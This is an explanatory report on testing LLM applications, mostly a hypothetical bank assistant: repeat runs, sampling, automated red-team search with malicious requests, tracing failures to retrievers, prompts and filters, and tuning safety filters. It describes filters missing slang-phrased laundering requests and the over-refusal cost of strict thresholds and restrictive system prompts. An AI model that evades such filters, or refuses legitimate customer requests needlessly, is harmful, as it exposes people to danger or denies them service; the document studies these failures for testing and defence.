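The application and the judge can both vary between runs, so IMDA advises testers to look at the average, lowest and highest scores across runs, along with the variance (how far the scores spread around their average) and a confidence interval. In AI Verify Foundation's pilot, participants in three of the 17 projects named repeatability as a difficulty.

Repeating a test helps catch failures that appear only some of the time. If the assistant gets a certain question wrong in one attempt out of five, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time, but ten runs will miss it only 11% of the time.

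Ten runs of 50 prompts can, however, provide less evidence than 500 different prompts. If the assistant always fails on some questions and always succeeds on others, the extra runs add no information, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures stays at 5.8%. Treating the runs as 500 independent tests would wrongly lower it to 0.6%. Rewording prompts can create a similar problem. IMDA suggests that testers who lack data can generate prompts from a small seed set, but the bank may learn little more from 200 variations on 20 questions than from the original 20.

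Testers with little money may run the full set once and repeat only a targeted part of it, such as the prompts with borderline results. This is a good way to investigate suspected faults, but the bank cannot use it to estimate how much the result for the full set varies. A prompt with a perfect first result could still fail on one attempt in ten, and the testers would miss this because they would not run it again.

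If results vary widely, IMDA suggests making the application more consistent, for example by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. The bank then has to release the assistant with that setting, since otherwise the test results would apply to a different product. The bank should also decide on the number of runs in advance, because an assistant that scores close to the threshold will eventually pass if the bank keeps repeating the test.

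### Prompts that customers do not send

The upper bounds in the table apply to real use only if the prompts are a fair sample of what customers ask. Suppose half the bank's test questions are about deposits and half are about mortgages. The assistant gets 1% of the deposit questions and 9% of the mortgage questions wrong, so its failure rate on the test is 5%. If 90% of customers' questions are about deposits and 10% are about mortgages, the failure rate in real use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.8%.

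The bank can correct for this by reweighting the results if it knows what its customers ask about, but reweighting can't make up for kinds of questions that the test left out. If many customers mix English and Malay in one sentence and the test contains only English, the results won't show how well the assistant handles such questions.

Participants in 13 of the 17 pilot projects had trouble finding or generating good test data, according to AI Verify Foundation. A new application has no records of real conversations, which would be the obvious source. A bank that tests its assistant before release is therefore partly guessing what customers will ask, and should check those guesses against real questions once customers start using it.

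Testers also deliberately use questions that don't reflect ordinary use. IMDA wants test sets to include questions where a mistake would do great harm, even if people rarely ask them. Litmus uses prompts meant to provoke bad responses, so a 95% score does not mean that 5% of the public will see something unsafe. Such tests are still worth running, but the bank should report their results separately from its estimate of failures in ordinary use.

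### Searching for failures

If failures are rare and the bank cannot run 92,100 prompts, it can search where failures are likely. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of search. The team, from BMW and two research institutions in Munich, tested models with malicious requests and tested two in-car assistants that recommend places such as restaurants.

STELLAR describes each request as a list of features. Content features include the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Style features include politeness and slang. A third group adds disturbances, such as missing words, fillers like "hm" or words that sound alike. For the in-car assistants, these features can combine in 11,664,000 ways.

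The search starts with 20 random combinations of features. A language model turns each one into a request, the application responds, and STELLAR scores the response, partly with an LLM judge. STELLAR then favours the combinations that produced the worst responses and creates new ones from them. It might swap the cuisines of two requests, turning an Italian restaurant and a German bar into a German restaurant and an Italian bar, or change a single feature at random. The cycle repeats for two or three hours.

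Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random search, a method that covers combinations of four features at a time, and, for malicious requests, an earlier tool called ASTRAL. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times, and up to 4.3 times, as many failures as the existing methods.

Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. The researchers grouped the failures from the malicious requests into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. Random search reached more clusters than STELLAR on four of the six models. On GPT-5-Chat, the model on which failures were hardest to find, STELLAR reached 98% of clusters and random search reached 96%. A search that concentrates on one weakness can overlook others, so using both methods makes sense.

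The researchers identified nine types of failure in BMW's own assistant. An expert who had tested such systems for seven years called them realistic and said earlier testing had missed two of them. In one, the assistant gave a driver technical instructions about applying a filter called "payment:card". In the other, a small distortion in the request made the assistant misread a place name. STELLAR found most of the examples of both types, but the simpler methods found some too.

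Some of the reported failures may be the judge's errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.79 out of 1 for malicious requests and 0.71 for the in-car assistants. A search that rewards bad scores may even favour good responses that the judge wrongly marks as failures. For BMW's assistant, the researchers reduced this concern by reading samples of the reported failures.

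With STELLAR, 27% of the malicious test requests to GPT-5-Chat led to failures, as did 80% of those to Mistral 7B, a small model. The search keeps returning to the kinds of request that have already caused failures, so these figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Random search does not measure this either, because it picks combinations of features without regard to how often people ask for them. A polite request for a nearby restaurant counts no more than a garbled one for an obscure bar.

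The bank also cannot put a search that found no faults into the formula for the upper bound, because the formula assumes that the tester picked each prompt independently of the earlier results. If the search finds a fault, the bank can run a second test to estimate how often it occurs. Suppose a search shows that the assistant often misquotes penalties when customers write in slang. The bank then collects a few hundred realistic questions of that kind and finds that the assistant gets 20% of them wrong. If 2% of customers' questions are of that kind, the fault affects 0.4% of all questions, or about one in 250. A random test with 200 prompts would have missed it nearly half the time.

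## How can a failed output be traced to a component?

A tester traces a failed output by following the request through the application to the first error, correcting only that error, and rerunning the parts that come after it. If the answer is now correct, the tester has found a cause of the failure. If it is still wrong, there is at least one more fault in a later part.

A record of the failed run may show that the retriever returned a bad document and that the answer was wrong. It doesn't show whether a good document would have led to a right answer, so testers still need to rerun the application with one.

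### Six steps for one wrong answer

An AI application might tell a bank customer that she will lose half her interest if she closes her deposit early, when she would lose all of it.

The bank should first check that the answer is wrong, because the reference answer may be out of date or the judge may have misread the reply. False alarms can outnumber real failures. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RECTIFY*, asked an assistant 100 questions about invented companies and scored its answers automatically. Depending on which of three search methods the assistant used, 74 to 89 answers scored low on at least one core measure. After the researchers set aside answers that matched the known ones, proper refusals and cases with no fault they could classify, 5 to 16 answers remained to repair. One small model, Mistral-7B, both wrote and graded the answers, so a better judge might raise fewer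 false alarms. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compared several automatic measures of answer quality and found correlations of 0.61 to 0.84 between them, so an answer that fails on one measure may pass on another.

Next, the bank tries to reproduce the failure by sending the same question ten times with the same settings. Suppose the assistant gets it wrong three times. One right answer after a repair would then be weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired assistant is right about 70% of the time. Ten right answers in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the unrepaired assistant would do that only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

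The third step is to read the trace, the record of what each part received and produced. For this assistant, it should contain the message as the input filter passed it on, the passages in the order the retriever ranked them, the exact prompt that reached the model, the model's raw answer, and the text the output filter let through. The bank has to save all this during the test, or it will need to reproduce the failure again with logging switched on.

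The tester then looks for the first wrong intermediate result, starting at the beginning of the trace because later parts work with the output of earlier ones. The input filter correctly removed the account number and kept the words "three months". The retriever returned three passages but put last year's terms first and this year's second, which is the first suspicious result in the trace. This search is manageable in an assistant with five parts, but much harder in an agent that takes dozens of steps.

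Fifth, the tester runs a substitution test, which changes only that result. The tester replaces the three passages with this year's terms alone, then runs the model and the output filter as before. Finally, the tester checks over repeated runs whether the wrong answer has gone. If the wrong answer persists, the tester leaves the correct passage in place and examines the next part.

### What a substitution proves

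If the answer becomes correct, the bad set of passages was a cause of the failure, meaning the assistant would not have failed without it. The bank still has to decide which part to repair. It could tune the retriever, instruct the model to prefer the newest document, or delete last year's terms from the knowledge base. Any of these might work, and deleting the old terms probably takes the least work. The retriever was arguably not at fault, since a page about penalties on fixed deposits is relevant to the question.

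A part can still be at fault even if replacing it with a correct version doesn't change the output. For example, the system prompt might also contain an old sample answer that quotes the half-interest penalty. Correcting only the passages or only the sample might then leave the answer wrong, and the tester would have to correct both.

The substitute also has to be something the part could have produced. Replacing the output filter's text with the right answer would fix every failure in the test, so the bank wouldn't learn which part caused each one. Similarly, if this year's terms are missing from the knowledge base, no retriever could have found them, so supplying them by hand tests the knowledge base and not the retriever.

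### Measuring retrieval and grounding

IMDA compares RAG to a student in an open-book exam. A student who gets a question wrong may have opened the wrong chapter, or may have opened the right one and then ignored or misunderstood it. Three measures help to separate these failures:

retrieval precision = relevant passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved

retrieval recall = relevant passages retrieved ÷ all passages that the retriever should have found

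grounding = claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support ÷ all claims in the answer

For short answers that make a single claim, IMDA suggests a simple yes or no for grounding.

In the deposit example, the retriever should have found only this year's terms. It found them, so recall is 100%, but two of the three passages it returned were wrong or useless, so precision is 33%. The model took "half" straight from last year's terms, so its answer is fully grounded, even though it gives the customer the wrong penalty.

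Most of the data for these measures comes from the output test. The tester reuses its questions and answers and logs what the retriever returned for each question. Listing what the retriever should have returned is harder. For questions generated from passages in the knowledge base, IMDA suggests using the source passages as the answer key. This fails when documents overlap, because the retriever is penalized for returning a different passage that answers the question equally well. Without an answer key, an LLM judge can still rate the relevance of each retrieved passage. This measures precision but not recall, because the judge isn't shown the passages that the retriever missed.

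IMDA advises testers to check recall first because models tend to be good at picking the relevant passages out of a mixed set. If recall is high but the answers are still poor, the model may be receiving too much irrelevant material.

| Recall | Grounding | Where to look first when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The retriever; the model followed incomplete or wrong documents |
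| Low | Low | The retriever; the model may have filled the gap from memory |
| High | Low | The system prompt, the model, or the amount of irrelevant material |
| High | High | Outdated or conflicting documents, a misreading, or the reference answer |

The bottom row may be common. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight RAG systems, pairing two retrievers with four models, on 4,162 questions from ten fields. A language model broke each answer into claims and checked every claim against both the reference answer and the retrieved passages. In the best system, which used GPT-4, the passages supported 92.9% of the claims, but 38% of the claims did not appear in the reference answer.

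Ru and colleagues sorted these wrong claims by origin. For every 100 claims the system made, about 29 wrong ones came from passages that also contained correct information, 3 or 4 came from irrelevant passages, and about 6 had no support in any passage. A developer who looked only for unsupported claims would have found about one in six of the errors. The count somewhat overstates the errors, because a true statement missing from the reference answer also counts as wrong.

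Ru and colleagues checked their measures by having people compare 280 pairs of answers. Their score had a correlation of 0.62 with people's overall preference, compared with 0.48 for the best rival framework and 0.70 between two human annotators. That is good for an automatic measure, but a tester diagnosing one failed answer should still read the passages.

### The Singapore Airlines test

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how these measures worked in a commercial test. Resaro, an independent testing company, worked with IMDA and Singapore Airlines to test the assistant that answers travel questions on the airline's public website. The assistant uses RAG and searches the airline's own databases by keyword and by meaning.

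The airline and Resaro chose to test for inaccurate and incomplete answers because the airline could lose money and trust if a customer had wrong information about travel requirements. They assembled 2,800 questions. About two thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions, altered with misspellings and synonyms.

Resaro tested the final output first. A language model split each response and each reference answer into claims. For example, a reply that travellers need a visa and a passport valid for six months contains two claims. A judge model then calculated precision (the share of the response's claims that the reference answer supports) and recall (the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the response). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a response with 90% precision and 60% recall scores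 72%.

The F1 score cannot show where an error came from. The model might have invented an extra claim or taken it from an irrelevant document that the retriever supplied. In the second stage, Resaro therefore measured grounding, retrieval precision and retrieval recall. It ran both stages on ordinary and altered questions. If retrieval gets much worse on misspelled questions, for instance, the developers know to make the search more tolerant of spelling errors.

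Resaro published its method but no scores. The recall of 0.95 in its account is only an example of how to read the measure. The exercise therefore shows that a company can run output and component tests on the same questions, but not how accurate the assistant was or which component caused most of its errors.

The second stage also does not show what caused a failure. It can show that retrieval recall is low, but the stage as Resaro describes it does not substitute components, so it cannot show how many wrong answers a better retriever would correct.

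### Twenty-eight errors and twenty-one repairs

That difference can be large. In a constructed example, the bank asks its assistant 200 questions and records whether the retriever found the documents needed for each.

| Retrieval | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 160 | 138 | 22 |
| Failed | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The assistant answers 75% of the questions correctly. It gets 70% wrong when retrieval fails and 14% wrong when retrieval succeeds. Retrieval failed in 28 of the 50 errors, so a manager might expect a perfect retriever to prevent all 28 and raise accuracy to 89%.

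The tester checks this by supplying the correct documents by hand for the 40 questions. The assistant now answers 33 of them correctly instead of 12. Together with the 138 correct answers from the other group, the total is 171 out of 200, or 85.5%. The gain is 21 answers rather than 28 because the assistant still answers seven of the 40 questions incorrectly.

The manager assumed that the retriever alone caused those 28 wrong answers, but the model also makes mistakes when it has the right documents, as it did on 22 of the other 160 questions. At that rate, it would get five or six of the 40 questions wrong even with perfect retrieval, and here it gets seven wrong. The questions a retriever fails on may also be harder for the model, for instance because they are vague or combine several rules.

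The gain of 21 is a net figure. The correct documents may have fixed 22 answers and made one right answer wrong, so the tester should compare the answers to each question as well as the totals.

The bank can use this result to see how much it could gain by improving the retriever. If its threshold is 90%, even a perfect retriever will not be enough. The remaining 29 errors all occur when the model has the right documents, so the bank should look next at the prompt, the model and the documents themselves.

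An ablation test measures how much a component contributes now, rather than how much repairing it would help. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines the usefulness of retrieved documents as the improvement over answering without any. If the bank's assistant got 60 of the 200 questions right with retrieval switched off, the present retriever would be adding 90 right answers. That is a good reason to keep the retriever but not a reason to spend the repair budget on it, since a perfect one would add only 21 more.

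The bank's system prompt restricts the model to answering from the passages, so a model without passages should refuse every question. The ablation would then make the retriever look more valuable than it is. To measure what the model can answer without the passages, the tester also has to remove that instruction, which means changing two things at once.

### Do better retrieval scores lead to better answers?

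Better retrieval usually improves the answers, but often by less than the retrieval scores suggest. When Ru and colleagues replaced a keyword retriever with one that searches by meaning, the share of needed claims that appeared in the retrieved passages rose from 74.0% to 83.5%. The F1 score of the answers rose with all four models, but with GPT-4 only from 50.3% to 52.7%. In another experiment, retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 raised the share of needed claims by 16 points but the F1 score by less than 2. The models also repeated slightly more wrong claims from the passages, because longer material contains more of them.

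Some retrieved information can also fail to reach the model. Applications often limit how much text they put in the prompt, and a packing step selects which retrieved text to keep. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) studied this step with questions that require facts from several documents. On one set of questions, retrieval recall alone explained 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Recall combined with whether the answer was still in the text that reached the model explained 25.7%.

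Even when the retriever had found every needed document, packing removed the answer from the prompt for 27% of the questions. The true figure is slightly lower because some texts expressed the answer in other words. The model's answer exactly matched the reference 50% of the time when the answer had survived packing and 11% when it had not. A tester who checked only the retriever and the model would see a good retriever and a model that seems unable to find answers in text, so the trace needs to include the exact prompt.

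Bala also tested whether the link was causal. On a second set of questions, a different packing method fit about 5 percentage points more of the needed documents into the prompt, but it did not include the answer itself more often, and answer quality did not improve. The main experiments used a small model and allowed only 160 tokens of text, roughly a short paragraph. An application that passes whole documents to a large model will lose fewer answers this way.

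Samuel, Yates and colleagues are more positive about retrieval scores in *Beyond Relevance* (2026). They tested 15 retrieval set-ups for written reports and found that when the retrieved documents covered more of the needed facts, the reports did too, both for individual topics and for averages across topics. They conclude that retrieval scores can replace some costly tests of the whole system. The link was weaker in applications that search repeatedly, since these can write a new query when the first search goes badly. Some of the difference from Bala's study may arise because their systems could use up to 50 documents per report, which made a tight limit on text less of a problem.

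Retrieval scores and answer scores can be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between one RAGChecker retrieval score and people's ratings of the final answers, but its authors doubt that retrieval alone could explain so strong a link. One possible explanation is that easy questions are easy for both the retriever and the model, which would make both scores rise and fall together.

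The word "recall" can also cause confusion. In research on approximate search, it usually means the share of an exact search's results that a faster, approximate search also returns. *ANN Search* (2026) reports that answers hardly got worse on three sets of questions when this recall fell from 100% to 40%. The approximate search may have replaced the passages it missed with equally good ones, so this finding does not mean that an assistant can do without most of the documents it needs.

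Sometimes the layout of the prompt needs to change, rather than the retriever or the model. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which moving the question from after the passages to before them changed the answer scores, although the retriever's results stayed the same. Six questions are too few to show which order is better, but the result is a reason to treat prompt layout as a component that can fail.

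### From diagnosis to repair

Supplying perfect documents simulates a repair, and a real repair may help less. Murugaraj and colleagues diagnosed the failures, made some of the changes that the diagnoses suggested, and reran the affected questions.

Seven answers had failed after a keyword search brought in irrelevant passages. The researchers added a reranker, which re-sorts the retrieved passages by relevance, and all seven improved. In eight other cases, the retriever had found documents for only part of the question. Retrieving six passages instead of three improved five of these answers, left two unchanged and made one worse.

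Both results support the diagnoses, though the numbers are tiny. The researchers compared the new answers with the original results, so some of the improvement may be luck. Answers chosen because they failed tend to look better on a second attempt, even with no repair. A simple control is to rerun the failed questions without the repair and count how many improve.

Swapping in a different retriever is another test that takes little work, because nobody has to find the correct documents by hand. When Murugaraj and colleagues replaced keyword search with a search by meaning, or with a mix of the two, the problem of irrelevant passages disappeared from all seven cases. On three other questions, the model had useful evidence but did not use it with at least two of the retrievers. For those three, the bank's engineers would look at the prompt or the model.

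### Removing one part at a time

An ablation test can make a part with a good backup look useless, as it did with the bank's input filter. In another constructed case, which shows how large this error can be, the bank sends its assistant a large set of harmful requests with each combination of its two filters switched on or off.

| Input filter | Output filter | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1.0% |
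| Off | On | 1.2% |
| On | Off | 1.3% |
| Off | Off | 9.0% |

Together, the input and output filters prevent 8 percentage points of harm. Removing the input filter alone adds 0.2 points and removing the output filter alone adds 0.3, so someone who saw only these two tests might conclude that the filters together prevent about half a point.

The bank could instead start with no filters and add them one by one, but then the result depends on the order, because whichever filter is added first gets nearly all the credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each filter's credit over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

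| Order | Reduction from the input filter | Reduction from the output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter first | 9.0 − 1.3 = 7.7 | 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 |
| Output filter first | 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 | 9.0 − 1.2 = 7.8 |
| Average | 3.95 | 4.05 |

The two averages add up to the full 8 points and show that the filters contribute about equally, but they do not predict the effect of a particular change. Removing the input filter from the complete assistant adds only 0.2 points, while installing it in an assistant with no filters prevents 7.7 points. The bank should use whichever figure matches its decision, and keep the Shapley value for questions such as how to divide a maintenance budget between two teams.

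Detecting small differences like these also takes large tests. With 1,000 requests, the first three rows of the filter table would have 10, 12 and 13 harmful outputs, a spread that chance could easily produce. Only the 90 harmful outputs without any filters would stand out. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra part, so two filters need four tests, five parts need 32, and ten parts need 1,024. A tester with many parts can at least switch off the pairs that seem likely to back each other up, such as the two filters.

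When parts depend on each other, adding up the losses from removing each one instead overstates their combined contribution. If a retriever and its reranker are each useless without the other, removing either one loses the whole benefit, so the sum counts that benefit twice.

### Repairing a captioning system by hand

The same difficulty affects repairs, as Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) showed in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. They studied a photo-captioning system much older than today's LLM applications, but their experiment is unusually thorough because they replaced every component's output with a corrected version.

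The system had three components. A visual detector listed words for what it recognised in the photograph, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without using the photograph, and a reranker chose the caption that fitted the photograph best.

Building better components would have taken a lot of engineering, so the researchers paid people online to correct each component's output. Some workers added words to the detector's list or removed them. Others struck out captions that made no sense or were badly written, and others picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components and asked workers to rate the final captions. They gave people only the information the component had, so the workers who corrected the language model's output did not see the photograph.

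They did this for 1,000 photographs. Correcting everything, including the ratings, cost $1,850.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best place to start. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the 29.1 from correcting everything, so some corrections worked only in combination.

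Some corrections made the captions worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model often couldn't build a sensible sentence from the corrected words. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the computer, the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses that it produced a caption about a person instead, which was less accurate than the original. A tester who judged the detector by this final caption would conclude that the correction was a mistake, although the new list was right.

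The reranker's lead also needs qualification. The reranker comes last, so every correction goes straight into the final caption, while a better list from the detector still has to pass through two imperfect components. The corrections also came from people who could see the photograph, and perhaps no software reranker can match them. Nushi and colleagues therefore measured the most each component could contribute, and the engineers would still have to find out how much of that they could achieve.

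Even perfect reranking could not give every photograph a good caption, because for 19.2% of them most workers found no good caption among the ten. Some failures also remained after all the corrections. One photograph showed a guitar, but "guitar" was not among the 1,000 words the system could use, so correcting the detector's list could not put it in the caption. The designers would have had to extend the vocabulary to fix that failure.

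## How are filters, system prompts and models tested separately?

A tester can run a filter by itself and count its mistakes. A system prompt does nothing without a model, so the tester compares the model's behaviour with and without the prompt. The tester can also run the model by itself on the same test cases used for the complete application.

### Why a filter makes a mistake

IMDA's procedure for filters starts with failures from the output tests. The tester collects harmful items the filter missed and harmless ones it blocked, then looks up the score the filter gave each item. If nobody logged the scores, the tester runs the items through the filter again.

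Some filters use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The filter blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold the developer chooses. This blocking threshold is separate from the pass mark for release. Other filters use fixed rules, such as lists of banned words. Some rules also catch near matches, such as "h8te" for "hate", by counting how many characters differ.

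Suppose the bank's input filter scores messages from 0 to 1 and blocks those scoring 0.8 or higher. In the output tests, it missed 20 harmful messages. Eight of them had fairly high scores, between 0.6 and 0.8, so lowering the threshold to 0.6 would block them. The other 12 used local slang to ask how to hide the source of money, and all scored below 0.1. A threshold low enough to catch these would block nearly every message, so the bank should add a second classifier or new rules instead.

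The filter also blocked ten harmless messages. It blocked six from customers who wanted a loan for a launderette, because one rule banned every word that starts with "launder". The other four scored just above 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 would still block those four and probably other harmless messages. IMDA therefore suggests adjusting thresholds by type of content. The bank could lower the threshold for financial crime and raise it for mild rudeness, where missing a message does little harm.

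| Failure | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item with a low score | The classifier does not recognise this content | Add another classifier or a rule |
| Harmful item just below the threshold | Threshold too high | Lower it for this type of content |
| Harmless item just above the threshold | Threshold too low | Raise it for this type of content |
| Harmless item with a high score | The classifier misreads the context | Give the classifier examples, if it accepts them |
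| Harmless item that matches a banned word | Rule too broad | Narrow the rule |

IMDA recommends nearly the same steps when an input filter misses adversarial prompts. But some classifiers return only "safe" or "unsafe", so the tester can't tell whether the filter missed a prompt narrowly or completely.

### What a stricter threshold costs

In a constructed example, a bank receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A strict filter threshold misses 12% of the harmful requests and blocks 5% of the harmless ones, while a looser threshold misses 30% and blocks 1%.

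| Result | Strict | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 12 | 30 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 999 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.7% | 6.5% |

The strict threshold stops 18 more harmful requests but blocks 3,996 more harmless ones, or 222 for every extra harmful request it stops. It is worth choosing only if the bank considers missing one harmful request worse than leaving 222 harmless ones unanswered. That could be reasonable for requests about self-harm, but hardly for swearing.

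The trade-off gets worse as malicious requests get rarer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests when only one request in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the filter catches every malicious request, it blocks about 100 harmless ones for each.

Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic, and this can reverse a comparison. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the strict threshold gets an F1 score of 0.91 and the looser one 0.82. On the bank's traffic, the scores are 0.03 and 0.12. Each threshold has the same error rates in both cases, but F1 also depends on how common harmful requests are. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, makes the same point about published results.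 Its own test sets were 44% and 100% harmful, while a filter it was compared with had been scored on live traffic that was roughly 97% harmless. The paper concludes that a published score alone is not enough to choose a filter.

### A sample that gives an error rate

Failures from output tests help with diagnosis, but they cannot show how often a filter fails. All 30 messages in the bank's collection are mistakes, so the filter's error rate on them is 100% however good the filter is. The collection also leaves out harmful requests that the filter missed but the model refused. If the bank adjusts the threshold using only these messages, it will see old mistakes disappear but won't see any new ones the change causes.

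To estimate the filter's error rates, the bank needs a sample of harmful requests and a sample of ordinary ones, both chosen without regard to how the filter handled them. People should label the samples. A random sample of traffic works for ordinary requests, but if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about one harmful request. The bank therefore has to collect or write harmful requests separately. If the filter misses 24 of 200, its miss rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 17%. The bank can then combine both error rates with its best estimate of how common harmful requests are.

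The bank should also choose the threshold on one set of requests and measure the error rates on another. If it uses the same set for both, the filter will look better than it is, because the bank chose the threshold to suit those requests.

Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg used a similar design. They collected 10,400 requests and 7,340 responses from red teaming of financial question-answering applications, and annotators labelled them as safe or unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that a filter should never block. One filter, the original version of Meta's Llama Guard, blocked none of them, but its true rate of wrong blocks could still be as high as 0.46% of harmless requests.

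### Do benchmark scores hold up on other data?

Filters often do much worse on data that differs from their benchmarks. With default settings, the four filters that Gehrmann and colleagues tested caught only 7% to 22% of the unsafe requests and 1% to 12% of the unsafe responses.

Much of this happened because the filters' developers had built them for general dangers like violence and hate, while many of the requests broke rules specific to finance, such as the rule against recommending a particular investment. But three of the filters also scored poorly on general content that could cause a public scandal, which they should have covered. Their F1 scores on this content were 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58, while their developers had reported 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76 on their own tests. Some of that gap may come from different shares of unsafe requests in the two sets of tests.

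The researchers then rewrote the filters' instructions to describe the financial rules. Google's ShieldGemma caught 35% of unsafe requests, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32.8% of ordinary business questions, up from none. A bank that counted only missed requests would have judged the new instructions a success despite these false alarms.

Filters can also perform poorly when the type of danger stays the same and only the source of the data changes. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts from 18 collections. These classifiers use a language model's internal activity rather than the text itself. He measured their quality by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

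In the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same collections, one model had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it, the overall AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For six collections with their own test sets, accuracy fell by about 1 to 25 percentage points.

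This probably happened because many collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A classifier could do well by learning that text in the style of office emails is safe, without learning what makes a prompt dangerous. Mixed collections showed substantial gaps too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Fomin's main results are for classifiers he trained himself, so they don't show how far a commercial filter's performance would fall. But his method suits any team that trains its own filter, and such a team should keep at least one whole source of data out of the training. In the Polish study, the version that scored best on familiar data was the worst on unfamiliar data.

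*GuardNet* (2026) reports the largest drop. A detector from the company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 new prompts. The comparison is probably unfair, because the researchers were promoting a rival system and the new prompts tested for harmful content, while Protect AI had built its detector for prompt injection. *UniGuard* (2026) found that PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised filter, did well on a benchmark of policy violations but failed on one for agent behaviour.

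Performance does not always drop sharply on unfamiliar data. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 on familiar data and 0.91 and 0.89 on data from two outside sources. The 0.89 needs checking, because the paper also reports that 3.1% of harmless items in the same data were wrongly flagged and 4.2% of harmful ones were missed. A classifier with those error rates must have an AUC of at least 0.93. The mismatch may arise because the error rates describe the complete guardrail and the AUC describes only its classifier.

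Language is another likely difference for the bank in Singapore. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 filters on 5,364 examples in Singlish (Singapore's everyday mixture of English and other languages), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and found that performance fell significantly. Their benchmark is deliberately hard. About a fifth of the original Singlish examples came from an automated search for messages that five existing filters judged wrongly, and 76.6% of all examples are unsafe. Its scores therefore do not predict how often the bank's filter will fail on ordinary Singlish.

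### The text that reaches the filter

An isolation test can also mislead if the filter receives different text inside the application. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages that a retriever picked for each question.

Adding the passages changed an average of 10.9% of the filters' verdicts on questions, from 3% to 24% depending on the filter. In 72% of these changes, the filter had been right without the passages. When the filters judged a model's responses, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts.

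On 1,569 harmless questions, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but two thirds of these changes corrected a mistake. The passages seem to push filters towards "safe", much as a looser threshold would, with more missed dangers and fewer wrong blocks. A single passage caused many changes, and adding more made little difference. Telling the filters to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five filters, a larger share of the changes in verdicts on questions were for the worse.

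The bank's input filter receives the customer's message before the retriever runs, so testing it with messages alone is realistic. The output filter may receive the passages along with the answer, depending on how the engineers connected it, so the tester should copy its exact input from the trace. The filter's job also matters, since GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was the second most stable of the five at judging questions but the least stable at judging responses.

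### Testing a system prompt

IMDA recommends testing a system prompt by running the output test's questions with and without the prompt. For data leakage, the tester checks whether the prompt reduces disclosures, whether it covers every type of sensitive data, and whether it makes the assistant withhold information that customers need. In a constructed example, the bank sends 200 requests for other people's details and 200 legitimate requests.

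| Result | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive details disclosed | 60 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 4 of 200 | 30 of 200 |

The prompt prevents most disclosures but also causes 26 more refusals. If 20 of the 24 remaining disclosures are card numbers with spaces between the digits, the bank can add that format to the prompt as an example of what to protect. To reduce refusals, it can state what the assistant may share, such as a customer's own transactions. If disclosures had risen with the prompt, the bank might have had to redesign it completely, according to IMDA.

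The complete assistant also gives the model retrieved documents and earlier messages, which may have contributed to the 24 disclosures. In its guidance on adversarial prompts, IMDA advises developers who change a system prompt to also test the model and prompt without retrieval or earlier conversation. If the same failure occurs, the model and prompt are enough to cause it, and the bank should work on them. If it does not occur, the tester can restore the documents and the conversation one at a time to see which causes the failure.

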